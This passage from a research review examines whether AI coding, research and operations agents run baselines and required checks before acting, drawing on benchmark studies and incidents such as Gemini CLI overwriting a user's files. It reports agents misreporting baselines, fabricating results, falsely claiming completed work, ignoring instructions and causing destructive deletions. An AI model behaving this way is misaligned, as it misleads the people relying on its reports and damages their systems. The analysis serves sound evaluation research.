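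Even a stable baseline has to be precise when gains are small. Liu and colleagues recalculated the rewards for 625 correct programs as if every baseline had taken 1% longer. Fifty programs that had received no reward for speed now appeared faster than the original.

They also found that the new version of a program can be noisier than the old one. In one solver, repeated timings of the original typically varied by about 3.5% of their average, while those of an agent's much faster version varied by about 34%. The standard-error formula for comparing two averages assumed that both versions' timings were equally scattered, so an agent that estimates the noise only from its baseline runs could be far too confident in its result.

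### What agents report in real projects

Outside benchmarks, a project's maintainers often have only the evidence that comes with a proposed change. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (Peng, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,130 performance changes proposed by agents with 1,130 proposed by people, all submitted to open-source projects up to June 2026.

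Agents and people gave some evidence for their claims about equally often, in 82.3% of agents' proposals and 80.6% of people's. Among the proposals with evidence, the main evidence was a benchmark in 46.1% of agents' and 57.2% of people's. Agents relied more on arguments from the code, such as pointing out that a loop now does less work. The difference in benchmark use had disappeared by the end of the period.

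Among proposals with evidence, 50.9% of those from agents and 52.4% of those from people included a performance figure. That implies that roughly four in ten of all proposals from each group included one. The true share may be somewhat different because the automatic search missed figures in screenshots and sometimes counted a setting, such as a memory limit, as a result.

People offered evidence for 73.5% of simple clean-ups, such as removing duplicated work, and for 82.8% of changes aimed directly at speed or memory. Agents offered it at similar rates for both, 83.0% and 81.7%. Maintainers accepted 54.4% of the agents' proposals and 73.3% of the people's, but Peng and colleagues did not test whether weaker evidence was the reason. A proposal also doesn't show the order of the work, so an agent that reports figures for both versions may have edited the code first and timed the old version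 afterwards.

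## Do research agents run the baseline before changing the method?

An agent that runs machine-learning experiments can report a better score without having improved anything, just as a coding agent can report a false speedup. In the largest recent study of such agents, at least half of the agent-written papers did not meet the requirements for reproducing a baseline. That count includes both baselines that never ran and baselines that ran badly, so it doesn't show how often agents skip the step.

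### What a fair baseline needs

In a machine-learning experiment, the baseline is the unmodified method, trained and tested with the same data, the same amount of computing time and tuning, and the same random seeds as the modified one. A seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices, such as a neural network's starting values and the order of the training examples.

An agent that copies its baseline from a published paper instead of running it can mistake the effect of a different setup for an improvement. Suppose a paper reports that its image classifier labels 70.0% of test images correctly. An agent modifies the method, scores 71.2% and reports a gain of 1.2 points. But the agent's machine has a newer version of the training software, and the original code would have scored 71.5% there. The newer software produced the apparent gain, and the modification lowered accuracy by 0.3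 points.

The published number is still useful for checking the setup. If the agent's own run of the original method lands far from it, something is probably wrong with the agent's code, data or training. The agent then needs to compare the modified method with its own baseline to measure the effect of the change. When retraining the original method would take too much compute, the published number may be the only baseline available, and then only a large gain is good evidence that the change helped.

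In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to edit the instructions for a set of research tasks. The edits show how researchers expect agents to compare methods. One scientist added that the new model and the older one must use "the exact same training set". Another allowed extra changes to a neural network only if the agent disclosed them, tested their separate effects and compared methods with equal computing budgets. A third set of instructions required the comparison runs to come from the agent's own logs.

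Sharing seeds can make a comparison more precise. Suppose scores vary from seed to seed with a standard deviation of σ, and the two methods' scores on the same seed have a correlation of ρ. Over *n* seeds, the standard error of the average difference is

σ × √(2(1 − ρ)/*n*).

With σ = 0.5 points and five seeds, the standard error is 0.32 points if the scores are uncorrelated and 0.14 if ρ is 0.8. A real gain of 0.3 points would be too small to detect in the first case and barely detectable in the second. This reduction in standard error disappears if the modification changes how the program uses its random numbers, as a new network design often does.

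### A loop that starts with a baseline

Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, released in March 2026, lets an agent experiment on the training code of a small language model. *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained* describes the procedure in the agent's instruction file, program.md:

1. Run the training script, train.py, unmodified, to get the baseline.
2. Edit train.py and save the edit in version control.
3. Train the model for 300 seconds and measure its score.
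4. Record the score, then keep the edit if it helped and revert it if it didn't.
5. Return to step 2 and repeat indefinitely.

The score is the number of bits the model needs per byte of text it wasn't trained on, so lower is better. A separate file, which the agent may not edit, prepares the data and computes the score.

Janakiram MSV, an analyst cited in Fortune (2026), reduced this "Karpathy Loop" to three parts: one file the agent may change, one metric, and a fixed time limit for each experiment. These keep most conditions constant, so each recorded run can serve as the baseline for the next edit. The first edit has no baseline unless someone runs the original script.

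If an agent skipped the baseline run, it could still compare its second edit with its first, and the final model might be just as good. But nobody would know how much better that model was than the original, and if the first edit made the model worse, a later edit that only undid the damage would look like progress. Another user's baseline wouldn't help, because a faster graphics card gets through more training in 300 seconds.

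Garry's List describes a progress chart of 83 experiments and 15 "kept improvements", the first of which is "baseline". That fits the instructions, although the chart doesn't show who ran the baseline. In a HackerNoon account of an overnight run, the user ran the unmodified script during setup and got the score for the agent to beat, so there was a baseline whether or not the agent followed its instructions.

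One baseline run isn't enough to show which edits worked. Suppose none of the edits did anything and the scores varied only by luck. The second run would beat the first half the time, the third would be the best so far one time in three, and so on. Over 83 runs, the expected number of new best scores is

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/83 ≈ 4.0.

The agent kept far more than four edits, so luck is unlikely to explain all of them, but a few may be useless. A lucky score also gives later edits too high a score to beat, so the agent may discard some that help. Running the original and final scripts again with several new seeds would give a fairer estimate of the total gain.

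freeCodeCamp reports a longer run by Karpathy, in which the agent tried roughly 700 changes in two days. About 20 of them genuinely improved the model, and their effects added up when combined.

### Improvements with nothing to compare

Autoresearch does much of the experimental design for the agent. *EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) leaves more of it to the agent. It turns 51 papers from two leading AI conferences into 461 tasks, each with a research question, an outline of the method, and the paper's code with key scripts removed. The agent has up to 40 minutes to design the experiment, write the missing code, run it and draw a conclusion.

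The models included o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are far behind current models. Of the cases where the researchers tested the code, even the best agent got only 0.5% fully right, with a correct design, correct code that ran, and a correct conclusion.

| Phase | Failure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Incomplete or misclassified variables | 16.05% |
| Implementation | Missing essential components | 39.71% |
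| Execution | Errors in the software environment | 29.38% |
| Execution | Errors in scripts and files | 23.84% |
| Conclusion | Missing content | 26.18% |
| Conclusion | Incorrect interpretation | 19.66% |

These shares add up to more than 100%, so they are not parts of a single total. They probably apply to each phase separately.

One of the incorrect interpretations was a claim of improvement without a baseline. The experiment tested a mathematical transform meant to reduce the damage from rounding in a language model that stores its numbers in only 4 bits to save memory. An agent claimed that the transform improved performance but had no comparison with the 4-bit model without the transform.

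That is only an example, though, and the 19.66% covers every kind of misreading. Other missing baselines may fall under missing components, if the agent never wrote the code for the comparison. Kon and colleagues also found that agents in the OpenHands harness often gave plausible answers without running the experiment. Those agents measured neither the old method nor the new one, so saying they skipped the baseline would understate the problem.

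### Baselines that ran and fell short

*Into the Unknown* tests much newer models on longer projects. Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers, in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. Each agent received the original paper, its code and data, and detailed instructions, and had to carry out the research and write a new paper. The agents had no time limit, and the researchers restarted any that stopped early, up to five times.

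Nine agents each attempted all 15 problems, producing 135 papers. None met every condition the scientists had set. In 114 of them, the grading found at least one breach of research integrity, such as numbers that contradicted the logs. Only GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote any papers that passed this check.

At least 69 of the 135 papers failed requirements for reproducing the baseline. GPT-6 Astra failed them in 5 of its 15 papers, while the three models with downloadable weights, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, failed them in 31 of 45. An agent could fail by never running the baseline, running it under the wrong conditions, or getting a result too far from the original.

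In the grading, 15 papers had misreported baseline results, 12 of them by the same three models, and 21 had misleading comparisons or conclusions. False claims of completed work appeared in 68 papers, but these covered all kinds of work. Lee and colleagues also cite an earlier benchmark, MLR-Bench, in which roughly 80% of coding agents' tasks had fabricated or invalid results, though that figure isn't specific to baselines either.

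In one logged run, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had to reproduce a neural network that predicts molecular energies, then study the molecules the network gets wrong. The agent's version did not meet the required standard. After substantial experiments, the agent disclosed the shortfall in its paper, attributed it to incomplete training, and argued from another test that its conclusions would still hold.

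This agent ran the baseline, found it too weak and told its readers, who could then discount the results. But a list of the errors made by a poorly trained network may reflect the poor training more than the method. Telling the agent to run the baseline first would not have solved this, because it already had the result. As with the bug reports that told agents to reproduce a bug and then fix it whether or not they succeeded, the instructions need to say what to do if the first step fails. Here, they should say whether to keep working on the baseline or stop.

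Another Claude Opus 4.8 agent didn't notice that its baseline had failed. It was reproducing a model of waves in plasma and had to get nine frequencies to within 5% of their correct values. It reported a largest error of 1.73% and moved on. Lee and colleagues point out that it had divided all the errors by the largest frequency in the set, instead of dividing each by the frequency it belonged to. One frequency should have been 0.25 but came out as 0.234, an error of 6.4%.

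An agent can also match the published result on the wrong test. In a third project, the agent had to reproduce the original paper's scores on either handwritten digits or maps of terrain before going further. The agent, again running Claude Opus 4.8, accepted a match on artificial data and later declared the paper "complete and fully verified". In a fourth project, the same model left the baseline's curve out of a required comparison of three methods. It then checked that all its files were present, which couldn't reveal the missing curve.

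Lee and colleagues audited 64 runs for three recurring faults. In 34 runs, the agent noticed it had missed a requirement and carried on without fixing it, as in the molecule project. This happened in 8 of the 10 audited runs with Claude Opus 4.8 but only 2 of the 12 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The missed requirement was not always a baseline. The audit also did not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, the two agents that passed the most requirements.

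Some of the faults are debatable. One agent had to run several methods ten times each but ran a simple grid search only once, because it involved no random choices and would give the same answer every time. The audit counts this as an unauthorised reduction in scope, but nine more runs would have added nothing to the comparison.

The automated grader, GPT-6 Astra, was also one of the nine agents being graded and scored highest, so its lead should be treated with some caution. The low scores overall are better supported. On a sample of papers by three other agents, the grades agreed with all 41 of the scientists' judgments about whether a paper had met its research goal. Agreement was 83% on the weaknesses a reviewer would raise. The audit also found that the grader claimed in one case that an agent had quietly left out some data, which the files did not support.

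### Late comparisons and lost instructions

An agent that leaves a comparison until late may have to rewrite its paper. In *Into the Unknown*, Claude Opus 5 drafted a claim that one version of its model was "not competitive at any fraction" of the training data. While checking the draft, it found that it had tested that version only on the full data. It then ran the missing tests, which showed that the version was competitive.

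In two case studies for *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers and had researchers who had written those papers review the results. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in the OpenClaw harness and had six days, $3,000 for the model and separate credit for experiments. The reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers.

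One agent was studying how to control the personas that a language model adopts. It tested a rival method with an identical training budget only after an AI reviewer had rejected a draft, and the result overturned the paper's main claim. The agent accepted the result, but it had already spent hours of computing time strengthening the paper. Running the same comparison at the start would have taken no longer and left more time to try something else.

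In the other study, the agent was looking for a way to detect when new data differs from the data a model was built for. In its final self-review, the agent listed a weak comparison among the paper's faults because it had used its own versions of earlier methods instead of the released code. A new method can outperform a poor reimplementation of an earlier method without being better than the original.

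Both agents also had a rule about the order of their work, though it covered exploration rather than a baseline. They could not start writing for 48 hours unless another agent judged that they had explored enough. The persona agent planned to compare three methods over about 42 hours but settled on the first after 5 hours. The other agent committed to its main finding 40 hours earlier than planned. The rule controlled when they could start writing, but neither agent used the time to explore as instructed.

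Kirgis and colleagues report that the agents acknowledged such rules early on but later ignored them. They blame this partly on compaction, in which the harness condenses a long conversation to fit within the model's limits. Compaction could also remove an instruction to run a baseline, but the case studies did not test its effect separately from other causes.

Lost instructions do not seem to be the whole problem. A software fault reset one agent's session 14 times and the other's 5 times, and each reset erased some of the agent's accumulated context, yet the two failed in much the same ways. The researchers also repeated one study with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness, which gave the agent its instructions from a file at every turn. The agent still spent most of its model budget trying out ideas before it began to scale up a candidate method.

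## Do agents keep to a prescribed order of steps when they operate live systems?

Agents given a written procedure rarely do its steps in the wrong order. More often they skip steps, stop early, or run a required check and ignore the result. These mistakes can do more harm on a phone network, a bank account or a running website than in a code repository, because restoring old code doesn't return a live system to its earlier state.

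### One procedure, delivered in four ways

In *Beyond State Machines*, Garigipati, Ayan and colleagues (2026) gave agents a simplified version of the procedure a mobile network uses to assign an address to a phone. The agent checks that the phone is authorised, looks up whether it has a permanent address, and records the address. If the phone has none, the agent must first request a temporary one, so it needs the result of each step to choose the next. In the case they tested, the phone had a permanent address, so the correct run had exactly three steps.

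The agents received the procedure in one of four ways:

1. **Standing instructions.** The agent's system prompt contains a set of procedures, and the agent picks the one that fits the request.
2. **Database.** The agent retrieves the procedures before it starts.
3. **Request.** The user, or another agent, spells out the steps when asking for the address.
4. **Single tool.** The agent calls one tool, and ordinary code inside it carries out all the steps.

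The single tool only requires the model to choose it and report the result, while the other three methods require the model to make a decision at every step.

A run counted as correct only if the agent's tool calls matched the procedure exactly. The study sorts failures into five types.

| Error | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| Wrong tool | Called a tool from outside the procedure, got a tool's name wrong, or gave it the wrong inputs |
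| Duplicate tool | Repeated a valid step unnecessarily |
| Premature stop | Did the early steps in the right order, then stopped |
| Wrong order | Did every step, but in a different order |
| No tool calls | Did nothing |

An agent that skips the authorisation and does the other two steps doesn't fit neatly into any of these types, because it has neither stopped early nor done every step. The general description of a wrong-tool error might cover it, but none of the three listed forms does. The study therefore doesn't show how often agents skip a first step.

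Four Qwen models each ran the procedure 50 times per method, and no run had the steps in the wrong order. The three larger models were usually correct, but the smallest, with 0.8 billion parameters, often failed. Runs with the single tool were correct most often and took the least time. Most errors with the single tool came from the smallest model calling it more than once.

### Fifty steps

Three steps are too few to challenge most models, so Garigipati and colleagues also tested procedures of 5 to 50 steps. Each step called a different tool to fetch one statistic about the network. The agent's standing instructions contained the procedure. Each of the three larger models made 30 runs at each length.

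Qwen-9B and Qwen-35B were correct much less often by 20 steps, and Qwen-35B declined faster. Qwen3-Coder-Next, which is better at calling tools, stayed nearly perfect up to 30 steps but had dropped substantially by 50. In most failures on long procedures, the model stopped too early. All three models are small by late-2026 standards, so the lengths at which they failed probably don't apply to the strongest agents. The test was also artificial because no statistic depended on an earlier one, so it shows whether an agent can get through a long list but not whether it understands why one step has to come before another.

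Some decline is to be expected, because small error rates add up. If an agent does each step correctly and in order with probability 0.99, and errors are independent, it completes a 50-step procedure correctly with probability

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605.

| Steps | Correct runs at 99% per step | Correct runs at 99.9% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95.1% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 81.8% | 98.0% |
| 30 | 74.0% | 97.0% |
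| 50 | 60.5% | 95.1% |

To get 99% of 50-step runs right, the agent could make only about one error in every 5,000 steps.

Qwen3-Coder-Next's results suggest that the risk of error per step is higher in longer procedures. The model was nearly perfect at 30 steps, which fits an error rate of about one in a thousand per step. At that rate it would still have scored about 95% at 50 steps, but it did much worse. Garigipati and colleagues suggest that models have trouble staying consistent over a long history of calls.

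Errors also cluster. An agent that misreads the procedure at the start may get most of that run wrong and make no mistakes in other runs. In the extreme case, it gets every step wrong in one run out of 100 and every step right in the other 99. It is still correct on 99% of steps, but 99% of its runs are correct instead of 60%. But dependence between steps can also cause more errors, since one failed step can ruin every later step that relies on it.

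### Right result, wrong procedure

Customer service procedures usually require an agent to make certain checks before it changes an account. *AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), an early version of the benchmark SOPBench, contains 663 such tasks. Before booking a driving test, for example, an agent has to verify that the customer is old enough and has passed the knowledge test. An agent that skips both checks may still make the right booking if the customer happens to qualify, so the benchmark separately tests whether the final database is correct and whether every required verification came before the action.

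GPT-4o passed 69.1% of the tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 49.2%. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before acting, attempted only the healthcare tasks and passed 91.5% of them, compared with 73.8% for GPT-4o. All three models are now old.

*CXBench*, published in October 2026, also scores the outcome and the process separately. Seven models attempted 120 tasks, for a total of 840 runs.

| Domain | Correct outcome | Correct outcome and process |
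|---|---|---|
| Banking | 94.3% | 5.7% |
| Government benefits | 84.3% | 4.3% |
| Insurance | 80.7% | 17.9% |
| Utilities | 75.7% | 26.4% |
| Telecommunications | 67.1% | 26.4% |
| Healthcare | 13.6% | 2.1% |

Across all six domains, agents reached the right outcome in 582 runs but followed the required process in only 116 of them. Checking only the final state would miss the process failures in the other 466. The process score doesn't isolate the order of steps, so it can't be used to count how many of those 466 runs skipped a first step.

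In *MANTRA*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) break down which rules agents violate. They turned written manuals for airlines, shops and other settings into 285 tasks, with automatic checks on which tools an agent called, with what inputs and in what order. Six models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, attempted each task five times and failed 10,895 checks in total.

| Reason for the failed check | Share |
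|---|---|
| The agent never made a required call | 58% |
| The agent made a forbidden call | 20% |
| An ordering rule referred to a call that the agent never made | 18% |
| The agent made the right calls in the wrong order | 2% |
| The agent did none of several acceptable things | 1% |

Agents omitted steps far more often than they performed them late. The 58% figure overstates omissions somewhat, because a call with the wrong inputs also counts as missing, and one skipped step can fail several checks. But the calls agents missed most often were lookups, such as checking stock or reading an order's details. Many of the forbidden calls were changes that the manual allowed only after a lookup.

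In one benchmark task, a customer asked to swap an item in an order. Qwen3.6 36B made six lookups, found that the order could no longer be changed, and did not try to change it in any of its five attempts. Two smaller models read the order once and then tried to change it in all five attempts. Orders in the benchmark include a status, so the smaller models probably had the information they needed but did not use it.

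Anand and colleagues argue that looking up information before making changes separates strong models from weak ones. On the airline tasks, Qwen3.6 36B never made a change before its first lookup, while Qwen3 8B did so in 30% of attempts. But on the retail tasks, Gemma4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 always looked something up first and still succeeded in only 28.8% and 29.5% of attempts. A single lookup satisfies this measure, even if the agent needed four or ignored the result.

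In the same results, failures clustered strongly by task. GPT-5.4 mini succeeded in 56.8% of its attempts at the telecom tasks. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, the model would succeed in all five attempts on only about 6% of tasks, but it did so on 45.2%. It completed some tasks reliably and others hardly ever, so retrying a failed task is less likely to help than the average success rate suggests.

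A benchmark can also fail to detect when an agent ignores what it looked up. *MENTOR* (2026) examined *SOP-Bench* (2025), a separate benchmark despite its name, and found that the benchmark's scorer doesn't check the inputs agents give to tools. In a patient-registration task, agents often looked up the patient's details and then entered different ones. The simulated registration tool returned the correct record anyway, and the scorer accepted the run. *One Step at a Time* (2026) reports that the best published scores on SOP-Bench range from 57% to 100%, depending on the domain, and some of that success may come from runs like these.

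Voice agents also skip steps. In *VAmoS Bench* (2026), eleven commercial voice agents handled 3,300 calls about payment cards and completed between 43.0% and 71.0% of them. Some resisted callers who tried to get around the identity check, but then skipped the required step of freezing the card.

### Diagnosis before repair

When a live service fails, the usual order is to detect, triage, diagnose, mitigate and learn from the problem, according to the survey *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026). Diagnosis comes before mitigation because similar symptoms can need different remedies. *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (2026) gives the example of a fault in the rule that one service uses to find another on the network. Restarting the service leaves the bad rule in place.

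*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could diagnose and repair 90 faults in live systems. Each agent had to submit a diagnosis and then a finished repair. The researchers also counted how many read-only commands each agent ran before it first changed the system.

| Agent and model | Read-only commands before first change | Correct diagnosis | Repaired after correct diagnosis | Repaired after wrong diagnosis |
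|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3 | 72.6% | 83.6% | 54.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 18.9 | 70.0% | 76.2% | 34.6% |
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.7 | 61.5% | 89.2% | 61.5% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 24.8 | 40.4% | 67.9% | 21.7% |

These agents typically ran about 20 commands to investigate before they acted. The benchmark asked them for a diagnosis, so the counts don't show what they would do if someone just told them to fix the service. Agents that investigated more did not diagnose better. Stratus with Kimi K2.5 ran the most commands and was right least often.

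Repairs succeeded more often after a correct diagnosis, though this may be partly because some faults are easier both to diagnose and to repair. Some agents recovered from a wrong diagnosis by noticing that the failure persisted and trying another repair. When Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 recovered this way, it took an average of 3.8 repair attempts, compared with 1.9 after a correct diagnosis, and each extra attempt on a real service is another change based on a wrong diagnosis.

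Clark and colleagues found that agents tended to settle on the first plausible problem they saw. In one online shop, the real fault was a missing setting in the part that serves web pages. Neither Stratus nor Claude Code inspected that part in any run, and Stratus blamed a low memory limit it found elsewhere. In another case, the fault was an invalid database password. One agent repeatedly mentioned the command that sets the password but still concluded that the system was short of memory. When the researchers added brief, unrelated faults as distractions, every agent's diagnoses got worse.

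Agents that diagnose an incident correctly may still choose the wrong repair. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) cites the microservice study's finding that 39.5% to 62.0% of correctly diagnosed incidents still got an invalid recovery action. Agents can also reach a correct diagnosis without gathering enough evidence. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) scores both whether an investigation named the right cause and whether it gathered enough evidence. *Incident-Arena* gives the *Cloud-OpsBench* figures as 0.76 for naming the cause and only 0.38 for completing the evidence.

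Newer models have trouble with the last step, confirming that a repair has worked. Fu and colleagues ran 3,000 trials on 20 incidents in live business applications, using models that included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The best configuration succeeded 64.3% of the time. The agent made every change in the reference solution in 1,638 trials, but 672 of those still failed. In 340 of these failures, the only problem was that the service had not recovered when the agent declared the job done. Sometimes a backlog was still clearing, and sometimes damaged records remained.

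Working longer didn't help. Agents that made no further changes after the full fix passed 69.6% of the time, while those that kept making changes passed 53.0% of the time. Fu and colleagues recommend checking the service under load and otherwise leaving the repair alone. They didn't grade the agents' diagnoses, so their results don't show whether these newer agents understood the fault before they acted.

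### A folder that didn't exist

In July 2025, Google's coding agent Gemini CLI destroyed a user's files because it didn't check the result of its own previous step. The user was Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the security company Cyware, who was trying out AI coding tools and isn't a developer. Gupta published a first-hand account as anuraag2601, in *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*, and Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files* carried a report by Mashable. The AI Incident Database has an account of the sequence:

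1. Gupta asked the agent to rename a folder and move its contents into a new subfolder.
2. The agent replied that it couldn't rename the folder it was working in. It proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there.
3. The agent ran the command to create the folder. The command failed, and the agent didn't notice.
4. The agent moved the files as if the folder existed.

According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, the moves overwrote all but one file, and attempts to reverse them failed. Overwriting like this can happen on Windows when the destination folder doesn't exist, because the move command can treat the folder's name as a new name for the file. The next file then gets the same name and replaces the previous one.

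Gemini's explanation was that the folder command had "likely failed silently" and that the files were in an unknown location. A model's explanation after the fact is only a guess, and this one doesn't fit well with files overwriting each other. The evidence for the sequence of events is Gupta's report and a session log Gupta posted, which the database's editor calls a "purported" record.

The agent would have prevented the loss if it had listed the new folder between steps 3 and 4 and stopped when the folder wasn't there, which takes one command. A harness could also have refused the moves until that check passed. If the files overwrote each other in the way described, a check after the first move would still have been in time, because that move would only have renamed the first file. The second move would have overwritten its contents.

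Listing the original files before starting would only have shown which ones were lost. A backup would have saved them, but neither measure would have shown the agent that its plan had already failed. One baseline at the start isn't enough for a procedure with several steps, because the agent also has to check before each step that the previous one produced what it was supposed to.

A year later, a newer model made a similar mistake. Thibault Sottiaux, who works on Codex at OpenAI, described a handful of reports of GPT-5.6 deleting files (quoted in Willison, 2026). Most often, the model had tried to set up a temporary directory by changing the setting that holds the location of the user's home directory, then deleted the real home directory by mistake. This usually happened when users had given Codex full access to the computer without a sandbox (an isolated area that limits what a program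 can reach). Before deleting anything, the agent could have printed the full path and stopped unless it was the temporary directory.

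## Why do agents act before they measure?

The best-supported explanation is that agents take a request to fix something as evidence that it needs fixing. Training probably encourages this, because it usually rewards the final result on tasks that nearly always need a change. The evidence for this is indirect, however. Agents may also respond with edits out of habit, lose track of instructions in long runs, avoid slow or broken tests, or reasonably judge that they don't need to measure first.

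### Rewards for the final result

Developers often train coding agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in high-scoring attempts. The score often depends only on the finished code. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), the repair agent's reward depends on whether all the tests pass after its patch. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes a model called DeepSWE (not the benchmark of that name) whose only reward was verified task completion.

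Such a score doesn't show which actions helped. *CUA-SWE* describes a training method that gives the same credit to everything the model writes during a run. If an agent edits first, tests later and passes, training reinforces the early edit along with the rest.

Testing first can still earn more credit on average if it makes success more likely, but the training signal is weak when the improvement is small. If runs that test first succeed 72% of the time and other runs 70%, it would take about 4,000 runs of each kind for that difference to reach twice its standard error.

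A check also uses up steps and text, and some training methods penalise length directly. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave shorter example runs more weight, so five extra steps would cut the weight of a 60-step run by about 1.7%.

A simple model with invented numbers shows how these incentives combine. An agent solves 70% of the tasks that need a change if it skips the check and 72% if it does the check, but checking reduces its reward by 0.03 per task. If every task needs a change, the agent's average reward is 0.70 without the check and 0.72 − 0.03 = 0.69 with it.

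Now suppose 20% of tasks need no change, and any edit to them scores zero. An agent that always edits earns

0.8 × 0.70 = 0.56.

An agent that checks first, and correctly leaves the code alone in 90% of those tasks, earns

0.8 × 0.72 + 0.2 × 0.90 − 0.03 = 0.726.

| Strategy | Every task needs a change | 20% need no change |
|---|---|---|
| Edit without checking | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Check, then act on the result | 0.69 | 0.726 |
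| Check, then edit regardless | 0.69 | 0.546 |

With these numbers, checking is worthwhile once slightly more than 1% of tasks need no change, provided the agent uses the result. An agent that checks and then edits regardless of the result does worse than one that never checks.

Adding tasks that need no change would have much less effect unless the reward also penalised unneeded edits. If the reward still came only from tests, an unneeded edit that broke nothing would earn it too. In the experiment on already-repaired code described earlier, the code still passed its tests after about four in five of Qwen3-Coder 30B's runs, so an agent like that would collect most of the reward on those tasks without checking anything.

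Training tasks can also make a baseline less informative. The self-play method inserts a bug into a working program, then weakens the existing tests so they no longer detect it. An agent that runs those tests before editing will see no sign of the bug, so it has to write its own reproduction to learn anything about it.

### Evidence from training

Gloaguen and colleagues blamed training for the unneeded edits in FixedBench, but they inferred this from the agents' behaviour and from published work on training. They didn't train any models to test it, and outsiders can't check which tasks companies used to train models such as Sonnet 4.6.

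One training study counts against the simplest version of this explanation, that rewarding only the final result teaches agents to rush. In *CodeMidas*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 on 5,545 tasks with a pass-or-fail reward. They made each task by removing a working feature from a real program and asking the agent to restore it. They kept a task only if the starting code failed its tests twice, so every task needed a change.

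| Average per run | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| File reads and searches before the first edit | 27.2 | 40.1 |
| Different checks after the last edit | 2.03 | 2.53 |

The agent investigated more before editing, even though the reward didn't require it. This is compatible with the incentive model if checking carries almost no penalty. The reward had no penalty for length, and runs could last up to 500 turns. With the penalty for checking set to zero, the model gives checking a score of 0.72, compared with 0.70 for not checking, even when every task needs a change.

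The experiment provides little evidence about baselines, though, because reading and searching don't measure anything, and a removed feature has no behaviour to record. Ye and colleagues counted checks only after the last edit.

They also compared runs on the same task at the same stage of training. Runs in which the agent wrote and ran its own checks had a pass rate 4.2 percentage points higher than runs without them (95% interval 1.8 to 6.6). Runs with more reading before the first edit had a pass rate only 0.7 points higher (−1.9 to 3.7). Training greatly increased this early reading even though it had no clear link to success, so a habit's spread during training doesn't prove that it helps.

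Mohsin and colleagues compared different rewards directly. They trained Qwen3-Coder-30B on example runs, then trained copies of that model further with different rewards, keeping the tasks and number of attempts the same. They tested each copy on 270 SWE-bench Verified tasks held out of training. "Precision" in the table is the share of correct patches among those accepted by the agent's own tests.

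| Further training | Tasks solved | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 26.8% |
| Reward for correct patches only | 39.6% | 28.5% |
| Added reward for tests that reject wrong patches | 40.7% | 38.4% |
| Added credit for the individual test conditions that catch errors | 43.0% | 41.7% |

Rewarding the model only for correct patches taught it to fix more bugs but barely improved this measure of its tests. On a separate set of patches, which was the same for every version of the model, that reward raised the share of wrong patches rejected from 73.0% to 78.0%, while the full reward raised it to 87.4%. The typical test contained no conditions that could fail before the further training, and 11 after training with the full reward.

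The full reward also includes a small bonus for reproducing the bug before editing, weighted at 0.2 compared with 3.0 for a correct patch. The agent can earn the bonus only if the patch is correct or the test scores above zero, so it is harder to get by running a meaningless script. The comparison doesn't isolate the bonus's effect, so it is evidence that rewards can improve tests, but not that they can change when agents run them.

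### Passing after a flawed process

Scoring only the outcome also affects the examples that models learn from. Sahoo and colleagues note that several public collections of agent runs, including SWE-smith and R2E-Gym, often select runs by whether they passed. A run that tested nothing and happened to pass counts the same as a careful one.

Their AgentLens study classed 122 passing runs (10.7%) as lucky, and such a filter lets these runs through. They fall into five groups.

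| What happened | Lucky passes |
|---|---|
| The agent made repeated, poorly planned attempts until one worked | 42 |
| The agent made a partial fix, and the tests missed the gap | 41 |
| The run was short and contained no verification | 19 |
| The agent took an unusual but valid approach | 15 |
| The agent explored at length without focus | 5 |

Only the 19 runs without verification, 1.7% of all passing runs, closely match the fault discussed here. The 15 unusual approaches may not be faults at all. Claude Opus 4.6 produced a disproportionate share of the unverified passes. Overall, 18.7% of its passing runs were lucky, compared with 0.5% for the older Claude Opus 4.5, so newer models aren't necessarily more orderly.

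AgentLens probably misses many skipped baselines, because it doesn't penalize a run for editing before measuring if the passing runs it is compared with did the same.

Process scoring finds more violations in customer service, where the rules are explicit. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) re-examined runs by GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench, which simulates customer requests to airlines and shops. Depending on the model and the type of task, 27% to 78% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes had broken a rule or failed the customer in some other way. These violations include false statements about company policy, so the figures don't show how often agents skipped a required step. GPT-5 also judged the runs, including its own.

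Developers can also score the process during training. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes a monitor that checks whole training runs for shortcuts, such as retrieving the original fix or altering the tests. A similar monitor could look for missing baselines. It would also have to check whether the agent used the baseline results, or training could reward checks that don't affect what the agent does next.

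### "Fix this" presupposes a fault

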